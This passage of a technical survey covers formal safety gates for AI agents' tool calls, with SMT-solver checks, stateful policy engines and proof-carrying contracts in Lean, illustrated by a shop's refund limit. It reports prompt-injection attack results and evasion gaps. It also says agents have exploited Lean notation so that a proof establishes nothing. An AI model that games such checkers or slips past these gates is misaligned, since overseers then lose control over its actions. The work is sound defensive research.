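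Together the two queries give the gate three verdicts. It allows the refund of 60 euros and denies a refund of 90, which would bring the total to 210 euros even without a fee. The refund of 70 may or may not exceed the limit, depending on the fee, so the gate can escalate it or tell the agent that the largest refund it can approve today is 65 euros, since 120 + 65 + 15 = 200.

If the facts contradict each other, no case can satisfy them, so the second query is unsatisfiable for every refund. Suppose one table in the ledger puts today's total at 120 euros and another at 0, and the gate adds both statements to the formula. The solver would then return "unsatisfiable" even for a refund of 10,000 euros, and the gate would take this as proof that the refund complies. The gate must therefore first check that *F* ∧ *A* is satisfiable. It must also not treat a timeout or an "unknown" result as proof.

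Agent-C, which checks calls during generation, tests whether the trace and the specification can both be true. This is the right check for steps the agent still controls, because one compliant continuation is enough. But the payment company sets the fee, so the rule has to hold for every fee it might charge.

### When a satisfiable formula counts as proof

Wu and colleagues use the first query. Their agent must submit each action as JSON with a fixed set of fields, and a program that uses no language model translates it into a formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether the current state, the action and the safety rules can all be true together. If they can, the action runs. Wu and colleagues call Z3's solution an "unforgeable proof" that the action is consistent with the rules. Such a gate would approve the refund of 70 euros if its formula did not specify the fee.

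In the paper's payment test, however, every number in the formula is fixed. The state consists of the money already sent, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level, which start at 0, 500 and 1. A transfer adds its amount to the money sent and leaves the limit unchanged. The formula therefore describes exactly one case, and a rule that is consistent with that case is guaranteed to hold. If the agent sends 350 and then tries to send 250, the total of 600 exceeds the limit and the formula is unsatisfiable. The verdict is correct, but a program could also reach it by adding the two amounts and comparing the total with 500.

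A second rule allows a limit other than 500 only if the agent's privilege is at least 10. The paper's formulas give the amount sent and the limit after each action, but not the privilege. A solver that received only these formulas could set the new privilege to 10 and accept the agent's request to raise the limit to 600. The paper's derivation avoids this by combining the new limit with the old privilege, and according to an appendix, the software fixes the privilege at 1, so the implementation probably does not have this gap.

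The missing line is a frame condition, which states that anything an action does not mention stays the same. Developers easily forget such lines. When the gate checks whether the rule is satisfiable, a missing frame condition can let a forbidden action through, because the solver can fill in the unstated value with one that satisfies the rule. If the gate checked the negated rule instead, the solver would find a value that violates the rule, and the gate would refuse the action.

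The paper's main theorem states that every state the agent can reach satisfies the rules. To get from "satisfiable" to "the next state is safe", the proof assumes that the real action does exactly what the formula describes and has no side effects. The paper also models each action as having exactly one outcome. The step is valid under both assumptions, but the theorem does not cover a refund with an unknown fee, which has many possible outcomes.

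Wu and colleagues tested the system on 90 short payment scenarios: 30 in which the agent tries to split a large payment, 30 in which it tries to change the limit or its own privileges, and 30 ordinary payments. With five models, the gate blocked every attack and allowed every ordinary payment. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid actions to check. A gate that checked each call separately scored 50 percent with four of the five models, and a language model acting as judge scored between 43.3 and 100 percent. Z3 took 0.44 milliseconds on average, and the judge took about 15 seconds. The researchers present the scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical benchmark, and acknowledge that an agent can exploit any gap left by a rule the developers forgot to write.

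### What stateful engines keep track of

The split payments got past the simpler gate because it kept no record of earlier calls. Engines that keep a record differ in what they store. Sapien stores the agent's position in a permitted sequence, and Tether stores labels that follow information from file to file. ActGov (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the situation before each call to a fixed list of short answers. David and colleagues' alignment contracts are evaluated against the whole trace of effects so far.

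| Engine | Rule language | State | Checked by machine before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | Regular expressions over tool calls, with conditions in Python | Position in the sequence, results of earlier calls | No formal proof |
| Tether | Rules embedded in Lean | Labels on files and hosts, the agent's exposure and privilege | Properties of the language and seven properties of one policy |
| ActGov | Rules over records with a limited set of values | Records derived from the history | Security assertions over all combinations of values |
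| Alignment contracts | Scope, permitted and forbidden effects, budgets, disclosures | The trace of effects | Core theorems in Lean |

In Sapien's language, the shop's policy might look like this:

```
confirm_identity@id
. read_order(order=PREDICATE(belongs_to_confirmed))@order
. refund(amount=PREDICATE(within_limit),
         destination=PREDICATE(allowed))
```

The dot means "and then", `@id` stores the call with its arguments and result, and each predicate is a Python function that can use the stored values. The same trace can sometimes be read in several ways. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and answer a question from Bob, searching the inbox before each task. After two searches, either one could belong to either task, so the engine keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, the engine keeps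 only the possibility in which that message is the Acme invoice.

A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker's text cannot influence the policy. As with CoDA, the shop would have to write the policy itself, and would still have to supply the day's total.

Tether tracks sensitive data as it moves between files, which the other approaches in the table handle less directly. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label. The label carries over through any number of intermediate files. Tether cannot yet count actions or add up amounts, so it would protect the shop's customer data but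 could not enforce R3.

ActGov's records store facts such as whether the task permits this tool, whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and whether the user still has to approve an earlier step. Ordinary code sets some records, and a language model sets others by reading the text and choosing from a fixed set of values. A third group combines these records with "and", "or" and "not". R3 would probably become a single record, "within the daily limit", and the code that sets it would do the addition.

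Alignment contracts come closest to R3, because budgets are part of the language. A call must be within scope, belong to a permitted kind, avoid the forbidden kinds, stay within the budget and send declared information only to approved places. The core verified in Lean covers budgets for a whole trace but not limits over a moving time window. The shop could work around this by starting a new contract for each customer every day.

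### Proofs about one action, all actions and all traces

The gate's proof that a refund of 60 euros complies covers only that refund. A solver can also check a whole set of permissions before the agent starts. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts an agent's files and network connections, uses Z3 to check that one policy permits nothing that another forbids, a property called containment. Cedar's analysis tool and AWS Greenlight run similar checks. Sistla and colleagues point out that the checks in Cedar and OpenShell treat each action separately. Such a check could prove that no permitted refund exceeds 200 euros, whatever the order or card, but not that a day's refunds comply with R3.

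ActGov also uses the solver only before deployment. For each security assertion, Z3 searches for a combination of record values *r* and a decision *v* such that

Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*).

This check applies the query with the negated rule to every possible combination of records at once. If the solver finds a combination that breaks the rule, a language model revises the policy, and an administrator reviews the final version. Zhang and colleagues deploy a policy only when every such query is unsatisfiable. At run time, a simple program applies the finished rules without a solver. However, the proof assumes that the records are correct. If the language model wrongly records that an attacker's account number came from the user, the verified rules may approve the payment.

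Tether's proofs cover whole traces of any length. For a policy with 24 rules, Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties in Lean. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot raise its own privileges. The proofs use induction to show that the property holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves it. A language model searched for the proofs, and Lean checked them. Lean also verified some general properties of the rule language. For example, adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing denial, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

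The theorem of David and colleagues resembles the safety theorem of Liu Yanglet and colleagues, but it explicitly requires the monitor to receive an accurate description of every effect. This requirement is hard to meet. For example, encryption hides the method of a web request from software that watches only the network connection, so a rule that permits reading pages but not submitting forms has to be enforced before the request is encrypted.

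Tether depends on a similar description, which its software infers from system calls and Lean does not verify. To test it, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations for which they knew the correct labels, carried them out in many different ways and compared the results. They also had a language model try to break through the system. The model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. However, the test included only ten tasks, which is too few to show that no gaps remain.

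### Results against attacks

Most security tests plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent obeys, so their results depend on both the strength of the gate and the model's own resistance to those instructions. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker already controls the agent, and check whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They replay known attacks, use another model to search for new ones and settle the remaining cases by hand. This is closer to what a guarantee requires, although failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

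| Attacks ruled out, in percent | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8 | 93.2–95.2 |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4 | 64.6 |

The gap between the columns is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task requires. Of the attacks that got past Sapien on Toolathlon, 84 percent depended on the meaning of a text. For example, a policy can restrict the agent to one summary file, but no exact condition determines whether the summary is faithful. Sapien can ask a language model to judge such questions, but the researchers assumed that an attacker would always fool it. In ordinary use, the agent completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it, losing at most five of the 97 on AgentDojo. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, mainly because writing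 the policy took 148 seconds.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its main test and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which a cautious company might want to stop anyway. Another 17 were stopped because of commands such as searching every file on the disk, which opens secret files even if the agent needs nothing from them.

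The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action, which excludes background processes and database queries. The test also excludes attacks that place harmful content where the agent is allowed to write, such as malicious code in a file it is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1 percent on the other require inspecting content, which no formal monitor can do. They also refined the policy over several rounds using runs from the same benchmarks, so it may perform worse on new tasks.

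On the same runs, the researchers tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. It caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy as text, false alarms fell to 3.5 percent, below Tether's rate, but it caught only 89.2 percent of the attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

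### When a verdict becomes a certificate

The simplest way to turn a record that contains only the word "allowed" into a certificate is to let an auditor run the check again. For the refund of 60 euros, the auditor would need the call, the ledger total of 120, the maximum fee of 15 and the version of R3 in force at the time. The check is one line of arithmetic. Repeating a check works only if the same inputs always give the same result, so it fails for Sapien's questions to a language model and for the records that a model fills in for ActGov. In those cases the shop could store the model's answer as an input. The auditor could then confirm that the verdict follows from the answer, but not that the answer was right.

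Repeating a solver query may take a long time, and an auditor who uses the same solver will also repeat its bugs. If the formula is satisfiable, the auditor can instead insert the values from the solver's example and check them. If it is unsatisfiable, there is no example to return. Many solvers can instead write a proof log that lists each step of the reasoning, and a much smaller program can check the steps. For the refund of 60 euros, the log would amount to this:

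1. The fee is at most 15 (from the facts).
2. The total is 180 plus the fee (from the facts and the action).
3. The total is therefore at most 195.
4. The total is more than 200 (the negated rule).
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

An unsatisfiable core lists the statements that contradict each other, but not the steps that lead to the contradiction. Wu and colleagues print such cores for blocked actions. The core for a split payment includes the starting balance, the limit, the two transfers and the quota rule, so it explains the refusal well. An auditor would still have to solve the formula again to confirm that these statements conflict.

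The choice of query also determines which actions get a proof. In Wu and colleagues' system, a blocked action produces an unsatisfiable formula, while a permitted one produces an example of a compliant case. If the gate negates the rule instead, the permitted refund of 60 euros gets a proof that covers every possible fee. The refused refund of 70 euros gets a counterexample, a fee of 15 euros, which the gate can give the agent as the reason for the refusal.

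A proof log starts from a formula, so the auditor also needs evidence that the ledger showed 120 euros and that the formula expresses R3. It does not matter who produced the log, so even the agent could run the solver.

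## Requiring the agent to supply a proof with each action

A gate that runs its own solver can enforce only the rules that the solver can decide. If the agent supplies the proof instead, the gate needs only a proof checker, and the shop can adopt rules that no program can decide in every case. However, a compliant call may fail to run because the agent does not find a proof in time.

### Proof-carrying code and authentication

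George Necula introduced this division of work in 1997, for programs rather than agents. Someone who receives a program from a stranger needs to know that it will not, for example, overwrite other software's memory. As Ciliberto and colleagues describe the method, the program and the recipient's safety policy together determine a verification condition, a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves this statement and sends the proof with the program. The recipient checks the proof before running the program.

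Necula demonstrated the method on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to select network traffic. According to the online summary *Proof-Carrying Code*, checking a filter's proof took milliseconds when the filter was loaded, and the system no longer needed an interpreter to supervise the filter as it ran. The checker did not depend on the policy, which the recipient supplied separately as logical rules.

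In 1999 Andrew Appel and Edward Felten applied the same idea to access requests and called it proof-carrying authentication. The requester sends a proof that the policy grants the request, so the server doesn't have to find one itself. Suppose the shop's policy lets team leaders read complaint files, and the personnel office has signed a statement that Mara leads a team. Mara's computer uses the policy and the statement to prove that she may read the files, and the file server checks the proof.

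Necula's proof can cover every run of a program because the program is fixed. An agent chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, so there is no finished program to prove anything about. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore propose Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2), a system that requires a separate proof for every call.

### States, tool models and the agent's view

In PC2, the parties first write a formal contract. For the shop, the parties might be the shop and a company that provides the agent. Its main parts are:

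- a set of possible states, where a state *s* contains everything the rules depend on, including any history they need
- a constraint *C*(*s*), which is true of exactly those states in which the rules hold
- for each tool, a model *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which is true if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* can pass through or end in state *s*′
- a function View(*s*), which gives the part of the state that the agent can see
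- a control step, a routine that only the gate can run, which keeps the contract in order between calls.

To apply this to R3, let *s* be the total that one customer has received today. The constraint is *s* ≤ 200. With a fee of up to 15 euros, a refund of *a* euros has the model

*D*(*a*, *s*, *s*′): *s* ≤ *s*′ ≤ *s* + *a* + 15.

The model includes moments during the call, such as after the refund has posted but before its fee has, because R3 must hold then too. It also allows totals that never occur, such as one in which half the refund has posted. These extra outcomes can make it harder to prove that a safe refund is safe, but they cannot make an unsafe one provable. If the model left out an outcome that does occur, the agent could prove that an unsafe call is safe.

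### The obligation

A call is admissible in state *s* if it has at least one modelled outcome and all its modelled outcomes satisfy the constraint:

Adm(*i*, *s*) ⇔ [∃*s*′ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)] ∧ [∀*s*′ (*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) → *C*(*s*′))].

The universal half holds exactly when no outcome breaks the rule, so it corresponds to the solver query with the negated rule. The existence condition is needed because a statement about all outcomes is automatically true of a call that has none. Suppose the developer modelled refunds only up to 500 euros, because the payment service treats larger ones differently. A refund of 10,000 euros then has no modelled outcome, and without the existence condition the agent could prove that the call is safe under R3. The condition blocks any call that has no modelled outcome. A solver-based gate avoids the same kind of mistake by checking that the facts are consistent.

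The shop can also create such gaps on purpose by removing from the model every refund to a destination that R2 forbids. The agent then cannot prove that a refund is admissible without proving that it complies with R2. Ciliberto and colleagues use this technique to add preconditions to a tool without changing the tool itself.

The agent usually doesn't know the whole state. It sees only *v* = View(*s*), so its proof has to cover every state that would look the same. This gives the obligation:

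Obl(*i*, *v*) ⇔ for every active state *s*, if View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*), then Adm(*i*, *s*).

A state is active if the contract has started and not closed. The agent may assume *C*(*s*) because the gate has kept the constraint true so far.

How much the agent sees therefore affects what it can prove. Suppose a customer has received exactly 120 euros and the agent wants to refund 60. If the agent can see the total, the worst case is 120 + 60 + 15 = 195 euros, and the obligation holds. If the agent sees only the total rounded down to the nearest ten, it must also allow for a total just under 130. The worst case is then almost 205 euros, so the agent cannot prove that the same refund complies.

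### R3 when the total changes during the proof

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the state can change in the meantime. Between calls, the gate repeatedly runs the control step, reads the state, and publishes a new numbered view. The agent names the view it based its request on and the number *n* of control steps its proof allows for.

Let *W*ₙ(*s*, *s*′) mean that at most *n* control steps can lead from *s* to *s*′ while the contract stays active. The delayed obligation is:

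Oblₙ(*i*, *v*) ⇔ for all active states *s* and *s*′, if View(*s*) = *v*, *C*(*s*) and *W*ₙ(*s*, *s*′), then Adm(*i*, *s*′).

Suppose the shop's control step also reimburses customers for return postage. In each step it may pay one customer up to 3 euros, but it withholds any payment that would take the customer's total above 200 euros. The customer has received 120 euros when the agent reads the total and again proposes a refund of 60 euros with a fee of up to 15 euros.

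| Control steps allowed | Highest total before the refund | Highest total after refund and fee | Provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 195 | Yes |
| 1 | 123 | 198 | Yes |
| 2 | 126 | 201 | No |

With two steps, the agent cannot prove that the refund complies, because the proof must cover the worst case that the models allow. The real total would probably stay below 200, as the fee might be only 2 euros and there might be no postage to repay.

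The longer the agent takes to find a proof, the stronger the statement it has to prove. If it needs *n* steps, the largest refund it can prove compliant is 65 − 3*n* euros. An agent that needs two steps could therefore refund 59 euros, or start again from a newer view and work faster.

The gate runs the call only if no more than *n* control steps have passed since the view. The proof authorizes a single call and expires if another call runs first. Otherwise, the agent could prove that one refund of 60 euros complies with the rules and send it three times.

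### A proof and a rejection in Lean

PC2's proofs are in Lean. For the refund with one control step, the exchange could look like this, with amounts in whole euros:

```
def C (s : Nat) : Prop := s ≤ 200

def wait (s s' : Nat) : Prop :=
  s ≤ s' ∧ s' ≤ s + 3 ∧ s' ≤ 200

def refund (a s s' : Nat) : Prop :=
  s ≤ s' ∧ s' ≤ s + a + 15

theorem refund_60 :
    ∀ s s₁, s = 120 → C s → wait s s₁ →
      (∃ s', refund 60 s₁ s') ∧
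      (∀ s', refund 60 s₁ s' → C s') := by
  intro s s₁ hs _ hw
  unfold wait at hw
  constructor
  · exact ⟨s₁, by unfold refund; omega⟩
  · intro s' h
    unfold refund at h
    unfold C
    omega
```

The gate supplies the definitions and the theorem's statement. The agent writes only the part after `by`. It names the assumptions, splits the claim in two, and gives the unchanged total `s₁` as an example of a possible outcome. To prove the claim about all outcomes, it calls `omega`, a Lean procedure that searches for proofs in whole-number arithmetic. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks the proof that `omega` builds.

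With two control steps, the gate adds a second `wait` to the statement. The final `omega` now fails, because the total could rise from 120 to 123, then 126, and then 201 with the refund. The statement is false, so no other proof can succeed either. The gate does not run the refund, and the agent gets an error message.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract between a family and a travel agency. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires the hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an expert the parties appointed. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking complies. Later the agent reads a malicious email and tries to send the family's passport to a stranger, but it cannot prove that this action complies either. The gate blocks both actions because they lack the required proof,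 without detecting the commission or the attack.

The gate can also use proofs to decide when to release a payment. Before the work starts, the family deposits the agency's 300-euro payment with the gate. When the agent proves that all the nights are booked and the visa has been granted, the gate pays the agency without asking the family again. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass first, the gate refunds the family.

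### Why the gate writes the statement

If the agent could choose the statement as well as the proof, it could submit a valid proof that 120 ≤ 200. The checker would accept the proof, even though the statement has nothing to do with the refund.

Comparing the text of the agent's theorem with the text of the obligation would not be enough, because the meaning of Lean source text depends on the definitions and notation in force, and a file can introduce its own. An agent could add a macro that replaces the written obligation with `True`. The theorem would look right and its proof would pass, but the proof would establish nothing about the call. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already exploited notation changes in this way in a system that accepted Lean submissions.

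The gate therefore builds the proof obligation itself, from the contract's definitions, the recorded view, and the exact tool and input the agent requested. It can do this directly in the kernel's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect. The gate also limits the axioms a proof may use, since an agent that could add "every refund complies" as an axiom could prove that any refund complies.

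### The main theorem

The main theorem of PC2 concerns the whole contract. In every run in which the contract starts, *C* holds at every instant from the start until the contract closes, whatever requests and supposed proofs the agent submits. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts a proof only if the statement is true.
2. The tool models include every state that the tools can actually reach, a condition called coverage.
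3. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies *C*, and from any such state it keeps *C* true.
4. The gate follows its algorithm. It runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each, and runs a call only within its window and after checking a proof of the obligation that the gate itself has formed.

The proof is by induction over the operations. The contract starts in a compliant state, by assumption 3. Suppose the state before some operation complies. If the operation is a control step, it preserves compliance, also by assumption 3. If it is a call, at most *n* control steps have passed since the agent's view, so the accepted proof applies to the state in which the call starts. Every modelled outcome from that state satisfies *C*, and by assumption 2 the model includes everything that can happen during the call. The state therefore complies throughout the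 call and at its end.

Like the safety theorem of Liu Yanglet and colleagues, PC2's theorem does not depend on how the agent behaves. It also covers the operation while it runs, because each obligation includes the tool models, whereas their theorem covers only the proposed trace. However, PC2's theorem is about the recorded state, so two more conditions, fidelity and adequacy, have to connect the records to the world and to what the parties want to protect.

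Assumption 3 is more demanding than it looks, because the gate may have to act before a rule is in danger. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that rents cloud computers within a budget *B*. Stopping the computers takes time, and they keep costing money until they stop. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which it can grow and *h* the time needed to stop everything. The contract then requires

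*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*.

With a budget of 1,000 euros, a rate of 6 euros a minute and a shutdown time of 5 minutes, the agent may run up a bill of only 970 euros. The last 30 euros are reserved for the shutdown, and the agent cannot spend them. If the control step reads the bill only once a minute, it has to act once the bill passes 964 euros.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent accomplishes anything. If the agent never finds a proof, the constraint still holds, but the customer gets no refund. A deadline can at least keep the contract from staying open forever, because the control step can begin to close it in time without the agent's help.

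### When a proof adds something to a policy engine

For R3, all of this checks a single comparison, which a policy engine can make by itself. The agent's proof would give an auditor more evidence, but it would not permit any refund that a well-designed engine has to refuse.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that writing such an engine's rules is the hard part. Their example is a travel contract with a budget of 2,000 euros for three nights. A limit of 600 euros per night keeps the trip within budget, but it also rejects a trip that costs 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the other two, which totals only 1,900. In PC2, the contract sets the budget but has no per-night limit. The example somewhat favours PC2, since an engine that kept a running total would also accept the trip.

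The paper's more general result holds regardless of the quality of the rules. If a gate decides based on the request and the agent's view, and never admits an inadmissible call, then every call it admits satisfies the obligation. No safe gate of this kind can therefore be more permissive than one that accepts every call whose obligation is true. If no algorithm can decide a contract's obligations, every safe automatic policy engine must reject some call whose obligation is true. An agent with a proof of that obligation could still make the call under PC2.

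The shop might face such a case if it let the agent submit scripts. Suppose a faulty delivery has affected 300 customers, and the agent writes one script to refund them all. No program can determine for every possible script whether it complies with R3. But the agent can supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the first refund and stays true after each one. In this example, the invariant would be that no customer's total exceeds 200 euros.

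To prove that each refund preserves the invariant, the agent has to use the fact that the script reads the customer's total immediately before paying. If the script read all the totals once at the beginning, a customer who appears twice in the list could receive 150 euros twice, and the agent's proof would fail at the step that requires a current total. A proof about a script also assumes that the compiler and runtime execute the script as its formal definition describes.

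A shop can use both approaches. Once a policy has been proved safe, evaluating it on a call and applying the safety proof gives a proof of the call's obligation. The agent could do this for ordinary refunds and search for a new proof only when the policy refuses a call that the contract would allow.

### Three related designs

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial agents. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic AI, first translates a firm's policies, such as a ban on trades above 10 percent of the day's available capital, into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, an intermediate program intercepts the call, adds data such as the capital available, and formulates the statement that the trade satisfies the policies. Lean then tries to prove this statement, and the trade goes through only if the proof succeeds.

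As in PC2, the agent does not write the statement, but here it does not supply the proof either. The protocol therefore resembles a gate with a built-in solver and can permit only actions whose statements Lean's automation can prove without help.

The abstract claims verification in microseconds, based mainly on a figure of 5 microseconds from AWS's testing of Cedar. AWS runs test requests through both a Lean model of Cedar and the production code, written in Rust, to check that their answers agree. On average, the Lean model takes 5 microseconds per request and the Rust code takes 7. In these tests, the Lean model is an ordinary program that computes "permit" or "deny" without finding or checking a proof, so the figure does not measure the protocol's speed. Rashie also expects Lean to settle simple arithmetic limits in less than a millisecond, which is more relevant but applies only to the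 easiest policies.

The protocol has two verdicts, "proven" and "refuted", and it uses "refuted" whenever Lean cannot verify a proof. This may happen because the action breaks a policy, because the automation failed to find a proof, or because a fact was missing. Blocking the action is reasonable in all of these cases, but the label matters because Rashie wants to translate failed proofs into the plain-language reasons that US law requires when a lender rejects an applicant. An applicant could then read that their debts are too high for their income when the software had only failed to prove that they were not. To give that reason honestly, the system would need a proof that the applicant exceeds the limit.

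*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives each agent step a Hoare-style precondition, which must hold before the step, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. Lean checks both conditions for every step and chains the results into a certificate for the whole trace.

In the shop, a refund of 60 euros could have the precondition *s* ≤ 125 and the postcondition *s* ≤ 200. The refund may run when the total is 120, but it can leave the total as high as 195. A second refund of 60 euros cannot be added to the chain, because the total may no longer satisfy *s* ≤ 125. Hoare's conditions describe the state before and after a step, while the obligation in PC2 also covers the time in between.

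Koomullil tested the certificates in a controlled file-system sandbox. They blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions, short of the 95 percent target the study had set in advance, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 percent. The certificates blocked none of the harmless actions that deleted or overwrote something.

A third of the unsafe actions were allowed even though Lean checked every certificate correctly. Koomullil attributes these failures to conditions that did not cover the actions, and the log shows which conditions need extending.

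*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, which covers answers and decisions as well as actions. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a predicate *φ* that a program can decide. An output *y* complies for the signed input *x* if *φ*(*x*, *y*) = 1. The AI system returns *y* with a proof. Before acting on the output, the user has an independent program check the proof and records the result. The paper's three demonstrations cover computing taxes, the conduct of self-driving cars and explaining recommendations. They use the proof assistant Rocq and a logic for signals that change over time.

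Because *φ* is decidable, the recipient could in principle evaluate it without a proof, but the proof provides a lasting record that others can check. Avni and colleagues' guarantee does not cover free-form text, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the published rules.

| Design | What the proof covers | Who produces it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciliberto and colleagues | All modelled outcomes of one call, from every state the agent cannot rule out | The agent or a prover working for it | Code, and theorems checked in Lean |
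| Rashie | One action under policies translated in advance | Lean's automation | Code and an online demonstration |
| Koomullil | Conditions before and after each step | The checking software around the model | A Lean library and a sandbox test |
| Avni and colleagues | One output under a published predicate | The AI system | Three demonstrations |

Nobody appears to have used real agent tasks, such as those in τ-bench or Toolathlon, to evaluate a system that requires a proof for every action. Koomullil came closest, but injected the unsafe actions directly, contrary to the study's planned design, and did not measure how much useful work an agent could complete. Ciliberto and colleagues leave evaluating their system to later work. It is therefore unknown how often an agent under PC2 would finish an ordinary task, or how much longer it would take.

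### Finding proofs in time

The main practical objection to these systems is that an agent may be unable to prove that a safe call is safe. No procedure can settle every obligation, as with Lean statements in general, and even if a proof exists, the agent may not find it before its window closes. In the shop's example, if a control step takes one second and the search takes ten, the largest refund the agent can prove safe falls from 65 to 35 euros.

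Most obligations need not be hard, however. Whoever builds the refund tool can prove a lemma once, for all amounts and totals:

if *s* + *a* + 15 ≤ 200, every modelled outcome of refunding *a* euros from total *s* satisfies R3.

After that, the agent only has to show that 123 + 60 + 15 is at most 200. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging each tool with its model and such lemmas, so that many contracts can reuse them. Lean's existing automation can handle routine arithmetic and claims with few cases, which would probably cover nearly everything a refund agent does.

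For harder obligations, the agent can call a separate model that specializes in proofs, which the shop doesn't need to trust. But the obligation contains the customer's refund total and perhaps other private data, so if an outside company runs the prover, it would receive that data. Avni and colleagues suggest that authorities publish their rules along with small language models trained on typical cases and their proofs. A shop could presumably run such a model on its own computers.

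*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes a theoretical version of this arrangement, in which models are trained to prove their answers to a verifier. Given an input drawn from a particular distribution, such a model will, with high probability, answer correctly and prove its answer. The verifier has a stronger guarantee, that no model can convince it of a wrong answer on any input. A weak prover therefore reduces the number of refunds the shop completes without making the accepted ones less safe.

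*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a talk from November, gives the best available indication of how well models prove things about software. It reports results for "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and a model writes both the program and the proof that the program meets it. Models succeeded in 82 percent of cases in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny is a language designed for verification, in which a solver fills in many of the proof steps. Success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent within a year.

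These figures are almost a year old, and current models probably do better. They also come from a harder task than most calls would require, because writing a program with its proof takes more work than proving that one refund stays within a limit. Still, the low figure for Lean, which PC2 uses, is a reason for caution about contracts with more complicated rules.

A high success rate per proof may not be enough for a long task. If an agent had an independent 96 percent chance of finding a proof for each call, it would find all the proofs for a ten-call task only about 66 percent of the time. Retrying would help if the search failed by chance, but hardly at all if the prover isn't capable of proving the obligation.

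The resources this method needs are even less certain than its success rates. An evaluation would have to measure the time and money agents spend searching for proofs, how often requests expire, and how much work it takes to write the contracts and models. Ciliberto and colleagues list most of these quantities but do not estimate them. A search that cost even a few euros would be hard to justify for a 60-euro refund, but a bank might gladly pay that for a large transfer.

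Until such figures exist, the shop could limit the damage from failed searches by giving the agent a tool that passes a case to staff. Calling the tool moves no money, so the obligation under R3 is easy to prove. A customer with a valid claim would then wait for a person to decide, instead of being refused because the agent ran out of time.

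## Trusting the checker and the facts it is given

A proof that a refund complies with R3 does little to ensure compliance if the checker has a bug, the premises are false or the payment service receives a different refund from the one in the proof. In security engineering, the trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The agent is not part of the trusted base as long as it can reach the payment service only through the gate. The shop's trusted base has six parts.

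| Part | How it fails | How the shop would notice | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts a proof of a false statement | A second checker rejects the proof | A small kernel, independent checkers, prompt updates |
| Premises | The proof rests on an unproved or contradictory assumption | The list of axioms has an unexpected entry, or "false" is provable | A fixed list of permitted axioms, a test for contradictions |
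| Path to the tool | A payment runs unchecked or with other values | The payment service reports a refund that no proof covers | Credentials that only the gate holds, requests that nobody can alter |
| Tool models | The tool does something that the model excludes | A new reading lies outside the predicted range | Cautious limits, tests, commitments from the provider |
| Records | An entry is false or out of date | The ledger and the provider's statement disagree | Entries made before payment, strict rules on sources |
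| Rules | A permitted refund defeats the rule's purpose | Somebody complains or reviews the refund | Review by people who know the purpose |

### Small kernels and second checkers

Because Lean's small kernel checks every finished proof, a mistake in a complicated procedure such as `omega` cannot make a false statement pass. A contributor to the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* makes the same point about Rocq (formerly Coq), but adds that a user can corrupt the program's memory, after which none of its results are reliable. The gate should therefore run the checker in a separate process that the agent's code cannot access.

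Kernels have bugs too, and several in Lean became known in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator checks a submitted proof against an independently supplied statement and a list of permitted axioms.

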